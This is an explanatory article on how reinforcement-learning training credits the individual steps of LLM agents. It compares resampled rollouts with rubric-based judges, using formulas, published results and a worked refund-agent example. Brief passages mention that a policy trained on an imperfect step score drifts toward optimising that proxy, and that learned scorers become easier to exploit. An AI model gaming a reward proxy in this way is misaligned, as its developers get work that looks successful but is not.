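# Crediting the steps of an AI agent by resampled rollouts or by rubric judgments when the environment changes

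## Step credit and what it means for an environment to change

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many decisions brought about a result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The problem is especially hard for AI agents, which are large language models that carry out a task over many turns by calling tools, running code or navigating web pages. They often receive only a single score when the task is over. Zhang (2026) counted 56 core methods from January 2024 to July 2026 for dividing such a score among the decisions behind it, in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. One approach restarts the task from a given step and measures how often the agent then succeeds. Another has a language model judge the step against written criteria.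 The two can disagree, and a change in the agent's tools can affect them differently.

An episode is one attempt at a task. A step is one output from the agent and the environment's reply. A trajectory is the full record of an episode's observations, actions and final result. An outcome checker, which may be a program or a person, decides whether the finished episode succeeded.

Much of the research uses three simulated environments. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores into a text game in which the agent types commands to find, clean, heat, cool or place objects, sometimes in rooms that never appeared in training. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request and receives its reward at the purchase. AppWorld, which *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal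 and colleagues, 2026) used for training, has 9 apps that the agent operates through 457 programming interfaces, and unit tests (short programs that each check one condition) grade the result. According to Zhang, an episode in ALFWorld or WebShop typically takes 5 to 20 turns, while repairing real software can take more than 100.

For a simpler case, suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. It has two tools. One looks up an order and returns its number and price. The other issues a refund, given an order number and an amount. The agent may look up the order first or just copy the details from the customer's message. Customers misremember order numbers and prices, so without the lookup some refunds go to the wrong order or are for the wrong amount. The outcome checker compares the refund in the shop's records with what the shop owed the customer.

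### One result shared by every step

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Training changes those probabilities. Ideally it would raise the probability of an action in proportion to how much that action helps, and reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the advantage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define it as

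$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here *s* is the situation before the step and *a* is the action. *V(s)* is the expected result if the policy carries on from *s*, and *Q(s,a)* is the expected result if it takes action *a* first and then carries on. When an episode counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, *V(s)* and *Q(s,a)* are step values, meaning the policy's probability of success before and after the action, respectively. A positive advantage means the action was better than the policy's average choice at that point, and an advantage of zero means it did not change the expected result.

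Developers do not know these probabilities and have to estimate them. The most common method in agent training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It makes no attempt to value individual steps. The agent tries the same task *G* times, each trajectory *i* receives a reward *R<sub>i</sub>*, and the advantage at every step *t* of that trajectory is

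$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Because *t* appears only on the left, every step of an episode has the same advantage, whatever happened in it. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantage but still makes it equal across steps. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, each step of that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each step of the seven failures gets about −0.38. The update multiplies the push on each token, a word fragment that the model writes, by that number. A long step therefore receives more total push than a short one, because it contains more tokens.

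Suppose the refund agent greets the customer, searches a help page it does not need, looks up the order, tries a refund with a typo, corrects it and succeeds. GRPO reinforces the useless search and the typo exactly as much as the lookup. In a failed episode, it discourages the lookup along with whatever went wrong afterwards. Gandhi and colleagues write that this is normal in long tasks, where successful trajectories contain redundant or lucky steps and failed ones consist mostly of correct steps. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

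The shared score is still right on average. Over many episodes, the lookup appears in successes more often than in failures, so the pushes on it have a positive sum, while those on the useless search roughly cancel. Yang and colleagues describe the final result as an unbiased but high-variance estimate of an action's value. The noise takes many episodes to cancel, and longer episodes tend to make this worse because more irrelevant steps share each score. Zhang cautions that length alone does not determine the noise, which also depends on the baseline and on how the agent's actions vary together.

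A second difficulty arises when success is rare. If all attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are all zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update from its outcomes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled attempts by a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on several long tasks. They found that 96.5% of the attempts failed and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Human annotators and a strong language model then reviewed the failed attempts and found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions. An action could qualify just because the environment accepted the command, which is a much lower bar than raising the chance of success. Still, the result shows that actions within a failed episode differ in ways that are lost when the whole episode receives a single zero.

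There is a serious case that developers can manage without step credit. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, blame small groups for much of the trouble. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

For a hard task with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues kept the hardest tasks in training, enlarged the groups and rewarded only complete success. Their 14-billion-parameter model completed 86.9% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test set and 67.6% in the harder one, and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. They also kept the policy close to its starting point during training and allowed it more turns at test time, so group size alone does not explain the score. They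 object to step scores because the scores are imperfect proxies for success, and a policy trained on a proxy drifts towards optimizing the proxy instead.

The result weakens any claim that long tasks *require* step credit. Still, thirty-two attempts at a task of several dozen turns take a lot of computation. Accurate step scores could let the agent learn more from fewer attempts, though inaccurate scores could be worse than none.

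### Two ways to credit a single step

A developer can estimate what a step contributed by restoring the episode to an earlier state and letting the policy run from there to the end several times. Restoring the state is called a replay, and the new runs are called continuations, or rollouts. Rollout credit is the success rate after the step the agent took minus the success rate after alternative steps from the same point. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to selected stretches of a trajectory, using continuations from their boundaries to estimate what each stretch added. The method needs an outcome checker and an environment that can return to an earlier state. Its results are also specific to the agent, since another policy might do better or worse from the same state.

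The other way to credit steps is to assess the record of a trajectory against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A judge is a model that decides which criteria a step or a trajectory meets. Rubric credit is step credit computed from the judge's verdicts, or from fixed rules that apply the rubric's items. The criteria can be quite general. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, they concern whether a step revealed relevant information, completed something the task requires, or was an invalid action. Gandhi and colleagues instead have the judge grade the finished trajectory and name the steps responsible for each verdict. Neither method needs a replay, and the method of Gandhi and colleagues works without an outcome checker. A related tool is the process reward model, which scores intermediate steps either after training on step labels or with only a prompt.

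For the refund agent, the rollout method would compare how often refunds are correct with and without the lookup. The rubric method would use a criterion such as "the agent confirms the order details before it issues a refund". As long as the shop's tools stay the same, both methods would probably credit the lookup.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Claims that a training method is robust to change often don't specify what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to fix this by separating which part of the process changes from when it changes. They list five parts: how episodes start, what the agent observes, how the system carries out the policy's choices, how the environment responds, and how it gives out reward. In their account, robustness to a change in one part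 is not evidence of robustness to a change in another. They also distinguish ordinary policy updates from changes in the environment, though both alter the data a training run produces. For step credit, three situations need to be treated separately.

The first is an environment shift, in which the tools, rules, interface or tasks change after someone has designed or calibrated the credit method. Suppose the shop updates its refund tool. The new version fetches the order itself, so the agent no longer has to supply the order number or amount, but it now requires an authorisation code. The agent could get a code by asking for one, though it has never done so because no earlier refund needed it. The lookup tool still returns accurate details, but they no longer affect the refund. The question is whether a credit method that picked out the right steps before the update still does so, and whether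 anyone would notice if it didn't.

Such updates are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, through 9,273 past versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Among servers contacted remotely every week, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Other benchmarks include similar changes. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds, alters and removes tools in simulated online retail and airline booking, and *Δτ-Bench* (2026) covers large collections of tools in which an update can invalidate a learned workflow or make a better one possible.

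Liu and colleagues also measured how such changes affect agents. Because many old server versions no longer ran, they had a language model rewrite the tools of 123 servers to imitate real updates, then tested 12 models on 201 tasks. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Added and modified tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant ones had little effect. These figures measure how well finished models adapt. They are good evidence that the problem in the refund example is realistic, but they don't show whether a rubric or a set of rollouts would have credited the right steps.

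In a different case, developers train an agent in one environment and then use it in another. The shop might move its refund agent to a hotel's booking desk, where the tools, rules and background knowledge are all new. By then the credit method may no longer be in use, and its scores may all have been correct for the training environment. The question is then whether training on that kind of credit produced habits that carry over.

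In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. Training on ALFWorld raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score there from 26.6% to 92.0%, but raised its scores in the other four environments by an average of only 3 points. Training on BabyAI, a simulated grid world, lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. All of these runs used GRPO, which doesn't credit individual steps, so the results provide a baseline for transfer without step credit but don't show which kind of step credit would transfer better.

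The last situation is policy shift, a change in the agent's own behaviour, usually through training. It happens in every successful training run, even if the environment stays the same. Once the refund agent looks up every order, the criterion about confirming order details is met in every episode and no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes this saturation in models trained on open-ended writing, where more and more responses satisfy a fixed rubric as the policy improves, and the reward becomes less able to distinguish them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that learned scorers can also become miscalibrated, or easier to exploit, as the policy's responses move away from the scorers' training data.

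Policy shift affects rollout credit by definition, because *Q* and *V* describe what one particular policy would go on to do. If the refund agent learns to notice a wrong amount and correct it later, skipping the lookup does less harm than before, and success rates from an earlier stage of training overstate the lookup's value. The question for both methods is how long a score stays valid as the agent learns, and how much work it takes to renew.

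These situations can also occur together. A shop that keeps training its agent while it updates the refund tool has an environment shift and a policy shift at once, and it cannot tell from a drop in the success rate which one caused the drop. Wibowo and colleagues could attribute the effects in their experiments because they had made each change themselves. They leave identifying the source of a change from interaction data alone as an open problem.

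## The case for rollouts: credit as a measured difference in success

Rollout credit rests on the view that a step deserves credit if it raised the agent's chance of finishing the task, and blame if it lowered that chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call this change "progress" in *Rewarding Progress*. They studied mathematics problems, where the conventional aim was to score each step for correctness or relevance. They argue that a model sometimes has to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach the right answer, and that scoring for correctness would discourage those steps even when they help.

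The definition is also practical, because developers can measure a chance of success by running the agent, without deciding beforehand what a good step looks like. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) applies the same view to agent teams and judges a message between agents by what would have happened otherwise. It argues that research on language-model agents inherited a constraint from physical environments, where researchers can only predict that alternative outcome because they cannot return to, say, the moment before a robot dropped a cup. With a program, researchers often can return to an earlier state.

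### How to measure one step

Let *R(τ)* be the result of a trajectory *τ*, again 1 or 0, and let *π(a|s)* be the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. The two step values behind the advantage, *A* = *Q* − *V*, are then

$$Q(s,a) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{take } a \text{ in } s \text{, then follow the policy}),$$

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

*V* is the average of *Q* over everything the policy might do next, weighted by how often it does it. To credit a step, the training system estimates *Q* for the action the agent took and for an alternative:

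1. It restores the episode to the state just before the step.
2. It takes the agent's original action and lets the same policy continue to the end of the episode.
3. The outcome checker marks the finished episode as a success or a failure.
4. The system repeats this *K* times and averages the results. Repetition matters because the policy samples its actions, so the same state can lead to success once and to failure the next time.
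5. It does the same with an alternative action *a′* from the same state, and subtracts.

$$\text{credit} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau_k^{a}) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau_k^{a'})$$

Without the subtraction, a step would get credit for the situation the agent was already in. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state and another that raises it by 0.20 from a worse state. Ranking the actions by the success rate afterwards can favour the harmful one, because the agent may still be more likely to succeed after it than after the helpful one.

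Suppose the shop has not yet updated its refund tool. A developer restores an episode to the moment after the customer's message and runs 32 continuations. In 16 of them the agent looks up the order first, and in the other 16 it copies the details from the message. The refund is correct in 12 of the 16 continuations with the lookup and in 4 of the 16 without it. The credit for the lookup is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50, with a standard error of

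$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{16} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{16}} \approx 0.15.$$

A rough 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.80, so the developer can be fairly confident that the lookup helps, but far less confident about the size of the effect. Smaller effects take many more continuations to detect.

The same procedure would give the agent's greeting a credit near zero, since refunds are correct about as often without it. It would also give the lookup about +0.50 even in an episode that later failed because of a typo, since the credit is calculated from the continuations rather than from the original episode's outcome.

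### Comparing states or comparing actions

The idea is older than language-model agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) described a "vine" method for reinforcement learning in general that branches short extra runs off a main trajectory. It gave much better estimates of the advantage, but it needed many more simulator runs and worked only in systems that could return to an arbitrary state.

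A written solution to a mathematics problem meets that requirement easily. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, return to an earlier point by giving the model the problem and the part of the solution it had written so far. They do this at each boundary between reasoning steps and sample *K* continuations, nine by default. The share that reach the correct answer is the estimate of *V*, and the credit for a step is the change in that estimate from one boundary to the next:

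$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau_k), \qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t) = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state before the step and *s<sub>t+1</sub>* the state after it. For the last step, the actual result replaces the later estimate. The method never has to pick an alternative action, because *V(s<sub>t</sub>)* already averages over what the policy might have done. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same difference to stretches of text of any length, which need not form complete thoughts.

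The formula assumes that the action fully determines the next state. This is true of written solutions, where the next state is the old text plus the new, but a tool call can return different results. If the shop's lookup tool sometimes times out, the value after a lookup depends partly on whether the tool answered that time. The difference in values is still right on average over many lookups, but a single lookup can get too little credit because the server was slow. To credit the decision to look up the order regardless of what the server did, a developer has to rerun the lookup in each continuation.

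Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of a correct answer. In one solution they show, a single step accounted for almost all of the increase, and the model always finished correctly from there. They also tested the main alternative to sampling, a value network, which is a second model that learns to predict *V* from the text so far. They ran 256 continuations from each state to get a reference value. Sampled estimates fell within 0.05 of that value in 70–90% of cases throughout training, while the value network's share started low and rose to about 65%. When the task was to pick the best of five possible next steps, the network did little better than random guessing for most of training. For these problems, running the model was a more reliable way to find the chance of success than predicting it. The comparison cannot show that this chance is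 the right thing to measure, because the reference values also came from continuations.

Forking compares actions directly. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the code and the system that runs it. For up to four steps in a trajectory, they restored the sandbox, sampled a different action and let the policy finish the task once. The credit for the original step was the original episode's result minus the fork's result. They chose steps where the policy had been uncertain, preferring file edits and shell commands to file reads. All other steps kept the shared group score.

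The two methods can give the same step quite different credit. *V* averages over all the actions the policy might take, including the one it took, whereas Li and colleagues exclude that action from the alternatives. Let *Q̄* be the average success rate over the other actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. Then

$$V(s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \bigl(1-\pi(a\mid s)\bigr)\,\bar Q,$$

and subtracting this from *Q(s,a)* gives

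$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1-\pi(a\mid s)\bigr)\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - \bar Q\bigr).$$

If the refund agent looks up half of all orders, its success rate before the choice is 0.50. The lookup raises that to 0.75 and skipping it lowers it to 0.25, so the difference between states is +0.25 and the difference between actions is +0.50. If the agent looks up 90% of orders, the difference between states falls to +0.05 while the difference between actions stays at +0.50. The difference between states measures how far the lookup beats the agent's usual behaviour, which is what a training update needs. The difference between actions measures how much the agent would lose by skipping the lookup. Under these weights the two always have the same sign. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) use forks to recover the difference between states. They draw the alternative action from everything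 the policy might do, and record a difference of zero if it matches the original.

Training results suggest that forked credit is useful. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model of Li and colleagues solved 41.7%, against 36.7% for a model trained with GRPO for the same time on the same hardware. Forks also produce extra attempts, some of which succeed where the original failed, and training on those could explain the gain. To test this, Li and colleagues ran a version that used the forks only to replace worse attempts with better ones. With a smaller budget, equal for all three methods, this version solved 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for forked credit and 33.3% for GRPO. The gap between the first two is modest, but it suggests that the credit itself contributed to the gain. In the full-length runs, adding a process reward model that scores steps by a rubric raised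 the result from 41.7% to 44.9%, so combining the two evidently works better than rollout credit alone.

These gains come without changing the expected direction of training. Setlur and colleagues note that using the policy's own advantages as rewards gives the same expected update as using the final result alone. *VinePPO*-style credit is therefore an attempt to estimate that update with less noise. However, forks that leave out the original action, or that score only selected steps, change how much weight each decision gets. Li and colleagues accordingly claim an unbiased estimate of the difference at a given step, but not of the training update as a whole.

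### When the difference is a causal effect

Using agents' ordinary records to compare the success rates of episodes with and without a lookup would take almost no extra work, but it could be misleading. The agent may look up orders mainly when the customer's message is confusing. Those refunds are harder to get right, so the lookup could appear harmful even if it helped every time. Restoring the state removes this problem because both actions are then tried with the same customer, message and order.

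*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the operation in terms of causal inference. It represents an agent's run as a structural causal model, which describes how each variable in the run depends on earlier ones. An intervention sets one variable by hand, and the agent then reruns everything downstream. Because the agent's policy is random, the result is a distribution of outcomes, and the effect of a step is a difference between two such distributions.

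Zhang states exactly what the comparison measures. Let *u* be the step, *a* the action taken, *a′* an alternative drawn from a stated distribution *q*, and *z* the state just before the step. The protocol *ρ* covers everything that follows: which policy continues, for how long, which checker marks the result and how the runs handle randomness. The causal contrast is

$$\Delta_u(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'}) \;\big|\; \text{same } z,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\bigr].$$

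According to the survey's first proposition, the average difference between paired runs is an unbiased estimate of this contrast if three conditions hold. Both runs must start from the same effective state, both actions must be possible there and keep a consistent meaning, and both runs must follow the same protocol. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, though any single estimate can be far off. Using the same random numbers in both runs may reduce the noise without changing the quantity being estimated.

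The "effective state" includes the text and anything else that can affect what happens next, such as the contents of the shop's database or a login session that is about to expire. Giving the agent the earlier conversation again does not restore an order that another process has since cancelled. Zhang therefore distinguishes between feeding the text back in, resuming the language model's exact internal state, and restoring a checkpoint of the environment. Records without replay must meet stricter requirements. The recorded state must include everything that influences both the agent's choice and the result, and the records must show both of the actions being compared in that state.

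The proposition also shows that a step's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the refund example, the alternative to the lookup was copying the details from the message. If the alternative were asking the customer for the order confirmation, the lookup might add very little. *The Trace Is the State* gives a similar example from agent teams, where some methods value an agent by deleting its message. Deletion changes what every later agent reads, so it measures the value of the agent's presence, when the question was whether this message was better than another the agent could have sent.

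Steps can also matter only in combination. Success may require the agent both to look up an order number and to use it, so testing each step alone can give both of them full credit for the same success. *Causal Agent Replay* instead estimates Shapley values, a game theory method that averages what each step adds across different combinations of the others. This divides the credit between the steps but requires more runs.

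### What a transcript alone cannot settle

Without replay or strong assumptions about the records, even the sign of a step's credit can be impossible to determine. Zhang proves this in a second proposition with a counterexample. A hidden variable *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The text before the step is always the same, the agent's action equals *Z*, and every episode succeeds. Two possible worlds produce these same records, but the action's average effect is +½ in one and −½ in the other.

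Suppose the refund agent's screen shows a flag beside half of the customer messages, but the logging software does not save the flag. The agent looks up the order when it sees a flag and copies the details otherwise. Every refund is correct, so the transcripts show equal numbers of lookups and copies, all followed by success.

In World A, the flag marks messages that contain a mistake. Copying from a flagged message leads to a wrong refund, while copying and using the lookup tool both work for unflagged messages. In World B, both actions work for flagged messages. Unflagged messages concern recent orders for which the lookup tool still returns an old price, so using it leads to a wrong refund.

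| Message | What the agent did | World A: lookup | World A: copy | World B: lookup | World B: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Looked up, succeeded | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Not flagged | Copied, succeeded | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| **Average success** | | **1** | **½** | **½** | **1** |

In World A, the agent would always succeed if it always looked up the order and would succeed half the time if it always copied the details, so the average effect of the lookup is +½. In World B the rates are reversed, so the effect is −½. The two worlds differ only in the results of actions the agent did not take, and the transcripts contain none of those results.

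A judge that reads only the transcripts must therefore give the same verdict in both worlds, so it can be right in at most one of them. Neither a stronger model nor more transcripts would help. Forks would quickly show which world the agent is in, because copying after a flagged message always fails in World A and always succeeds in World B.

A language model judge can also use what it learned in training, such as that checking an order before paying out money is usually sensible, and any documentation a developer gives it for the shop's tools. This information may well lead to the right verdict, but the verdict then depends on an assumption about how the tools work and stays right only while that assumption holds. The result therefore matters when the environment changes, because the text of a step may stay the same while its consequences change.

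The proposition shows that such cases are possible but doesn't establish how common they are. If a transcript records everything that influences both the agent's choices and the results, this particular obstacle disappears. Zhang also accepts that a judge's scores can be useful for training without identifying a causal effect. The survey classes them as predictions or proxies until someone checks them against continuations or another suitable measure of the effect.

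### Why fresh rollouts need no redesign

The rollout procedure doesn't refer to lookups, order numbers or any other detail of the shop. After the refund tool changes, the developer can run the same five steps in the new environment without knowing which part of the tool changed or rewriting a criterion. The continuations call the new tool, and the checker still compares the refund with what the shop owed. If the lookup no longer affects the refund, the success rates with and without it should be about equal, and the lookup's credit should fall towards zero.

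This holds only for *fresh* continuations. Credit the developer saved last month describes the shop as it was then, and a process reward model trained on those scores can reproduce the old values. Learned estimates already have trouble with unfamiliar material in mathematics. The value network that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested became less accurate towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps resemble the training data less, while the sampled estimates became more accurate. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that a network trained on one set of problems may not generalise to others, so they estimate values by sampling. Neither group changed any tools, so their work supports the reasoning but doesn't test it directly.

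The method does have three requirements of its own, and a change in the environment does not remove them.

- **Replay.** Li and colleagues call a sandbox "forkable" if any sequence of actions from the restored state leads to the same distribution of trajectories as it would have from the original. To get close to this, they reran candidate tasks and kept 3,472 that behaved deterministically. The refund agent would need a copy of the shop, since nobody can take back a real payment each time a continuation ends. Surio and colleagues note that live web search and tools that keep their own state need cached replies. When replay goes wrong, the credit can go wrong with it.
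- **An outcome checker.** Rollout credit can be no better than the definition of success behind it. If the shop's checker compared only the amount of the refund and ignored the order number, a refund to the wrong order would count as a success, and the measured benefit of the lookup would be too small. A checker written for the old rules also needs an update when the rules for a correct refund change.
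- **Some successes.** If 0 of 16 continuations succeed after a step and 0 of 16 succeed without it, the estimated credit is zero. Setlur and colleagues point out that a weak policy has advantages near zero at most steps for this reason. They let a different policy run the continuations, though one that is too capable can succeed from almost anywhere and also fails to tell the steps apart. With the agent's own policy, a score of zero may mean that the step was useless, or that it was the first of several necessary steps and the agent never managed the rest.

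## The case for rubric judgments: credit from reading the step

Many agent tasks do not meet these requirements. Gandhi and colleagues point to customer support and open-ended research, where no program can check whether the agent succeeded and writing one is often as hard as doing the task. An agent that sends emails usually cannot return to an earlier state, and an agent early in training may fail in almost every continuation. The case for rubric credit is that someone who understands the task can often still tell a useful step from an idle one by reading the record of the episode.

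### When almost every attempt fails

Suppose the refund agent is new to the task and nearly always formats the refund call incorrectly. It succeeds 2% of the time when it copies the details from the message and 4% of the time when it looks up the order, so the lookup doubles its chance of success. But if a developer runs 16 continuations from each choice, there is about a 38% chance that all 32 will fail and the estimated credit will be exactly zero. There is another 16% chance that copying will do better in the sample, making the lookup seem harmful.

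Success is this rare early in training, as the 96.5% failure rate in Zhang and colleagues' sample showed. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with eight attempts per task. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks.

The records of those failures contain far more information than the results. A fifty-step episode in ALFWorld has one result but fifty replies from the environment, including some such as "Nothing happens." This is why Zhang and colleagues could find a usable signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts, though their training method gives no positive credit to commands that the environment merely accepted.

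In a more demanding test, Fan and colleagues had a model estimate the probability that each step made progress, and looked at the nine ALFWorld tasks on which every attempt had failed. Steps that went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of the 3,600 steps, but 93% of the top tenth by credit. The instructions had told the model to look for roughly these things, so this mostly shows that it followed them. A comparison on other trajectories, which mixed expert and random actions, is more informative. Picking up an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.07 for any other object. The command has the same form in both cases, so the model must have compared the object with the task.

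A supporter of rollouts could reply that zero is sometimes the right credit. If the refund agent never gets the format right, looking up the order does not yet help it issue a refund. A rubric would credit the lookup anyway, on the assumption that it will matter once the agent learns to issue refunds.

### Rules written once, before training

The method of Zhang and colleagues, TRCA, does not run a judge during training at all. Beforehand, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark, five in each of three categories:

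- **Evidence** rules detect newly revealed information that the task needs, such as where an object is.
- **Execution** rules detect a completed operation or subgoal, such as picking that object up.
- **Invalidity** rules detect commands that the environment cannot parse or rejects, and repeated commands that change nothing.

Ordinary code then fills in the details of each task. If the task is to put two pencils in a drawer, it enters "pencil" as the object and "drawer" as the destination. It checks the rules against the action, the situation before it, and the observation after it. If the observation does not clearly establish a condition, the rule counts as unmet.

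In the nine-step solution that Zhang and colleagues trace, going to the desk meets an Evidence rule because it reveals a pencil, and an Execution rule because the desk is one of the places a pencil could be. After putting the first pencil away, the agent returns to the desk and finds no others, which also counts as evidence because it rules the desk out.

The reward has two parts. Let *O<sub>t,j</sub>* be 1 if step *t* meets rule *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *C<sub>t−1,j</sub>* be 1 if an earlier step already met it. Each category *c* has *M<sub>c</sub>* rules, which share a fixed reward budget *r<sub>c</sub>*. One part pays for every positive rule the step meets and subtracts for every Invalidity rule:

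$$r^{F}_t = \sum_{c \in \{\text{Evi},\,\text{Exec}\}} \frac{r_c}{M_c} \sum_{j \in c} O_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{|r_{\text{Inv}}|}{M_{\text{Inv}}} \sum_{j \in \text{Inv}} O_{t,j}.$$

The other pays only for conditions that no earlier step has met:

$$r^{B}_t = \sum_{c \in \{\text{Evi},\,\text{Exec}\}} \frac{r_c}{M_c} \sum_{j \in c} (1 - C_{t-1,j})\, O_{t,j}.$$

Zhang and colleagues combine them as 0.2 *r<sup>F</sup>* + 0.8 *r<sup>B</sup>*. With a budget of 1 per category and five rules in each, meeting a positive rule for the first time adds 0.20, meeting it again adds 0.04, and triggering an Invalidity rule subtracts 0.04. Over a whole episode, *r<sup>B</sup>* cannot add up to more than the Evidence and Execution budgets, so an agent that keeps meeting the same rules gains only the small reward *r<sup>F</sup>* gives for each repeat.

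To turn these rewards into credit for a step, the training code adds up the rule rewards from that step to the end of the episode, along with the final result, discounting each later step by another 5%. It compares this total with the totals for other steps that the agent took in similar situations during the same group of attempts, then adds the usual GRPO advantage. A step can therefore get credit for what the agent achieved afterwards, as well as for the rules the step met. If every attempt fails, the GRPO term is zero, but the comparison between steps can still favour one action over another. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this credit is an unbiased estimate of the true advantage, and unbiasedness is the main theoretical attraction of rollouts.

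Crediting new progress can also work where it can't be detected with code. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write research reports, a task with no single correct answer. Each question comes with a rubric for grading the report, and they also use it to credit the steps that gathered the material. For each rubric item, a judge keeps a list of the supporting points the agent has already found. When the agent opens a web page, the judge scores how much new support the page adds to each item, and the step's credit is the sum of those scores. A second page with the same facts gets no credit. A search gets the credit of the pages it led to, plus a small amount for useful snippets from results the agent never opened.

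### Criteria written for each group of attempts

The rules in TRCA assume that code can parse the observations and that the main forms of progress are known in advance. The method of Gandhi and colleagues, DRACO, assumes neither. For every group of six attempts at a task, a judge does the following:

1. It reads the instructions and proposes up to 15 criteria.
2. It reads each attempt and adds criteria, mainly about what that attempt got wrong.
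3. It merges the proposals into one list of at most 24.
4. It marks each attempt as pass, fail or not applicable on every criterion.
5. It names the steps responsible for each pass or fail. If the agent left something out, the judge has to pick the step where the omission mattered most.

The training code drops any criterion that no attempt failed, since such a criterion cannot distinguish between the attempts. An attempt with *p* passes and *f* fails receives the reward (*p* − *f*)/(*p* + *f*), and GRPO turns the six rewards into trajectory advantages in the usual way. The calculation uses no information about whether the agent completed the task.

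DRACO then divides each trajectory's advantage *A* among its steps. The quality *Q<sub>j</sub>* of step *j* is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it. A step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. If *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of tokens in the step and *N* the total over all steps, each token in step *j* receives the advantage

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\, w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\ 1 - Q_j & \text{if } A < 0.\end{cases}$$

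Suppose the refund agent's trajectory has an advantage of +1 and three steps of 100 tokens each. The judge cites the lookup only for passes, so its quality is 1. It cites the refund call for one pass and one fail, because the agent chose the right order but mistyped the amount before correcting it, so the quality is 0.5. It cites a search of an irrelevant help page only for a fail, so the quality is 0. The weights add up to 1.5 and *N* is 300, so each token's advantage is

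$$a_j = 1 \cdot \frac{300\, w_j}{100 \times 1.5} = 2\,w_j,$$

which gives 2 for the lookup, 1 for the refund call and 0 for the search. GRPO would have given every token an advantage of 1. The total is 300 either way, so DRACO only moves the push from one step to another.

If the same trajectory had an advantage of −1, the weights would be reversed and the tokens would receive 0, −1 and −2, so the useless search would be penalized most and the lookup not at all.

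Dividing by *n<sub>j</sub>* stops an agent from gaining influence by writing more. If the lookup took 400 tokens instead of 100, each of its tokens would receive 1 and each token of the refund call would receive 2, but the lookup's tokens together would still receive twice as much as the refund call's.

The formula never gives a step the opposite sign to its trajectory, so a mistaken citation cannot turn a reward into a punishment. But the same rule means that a useful lookup in a below-average attempt can at best escape blame, whereas rollout credit could reward it.

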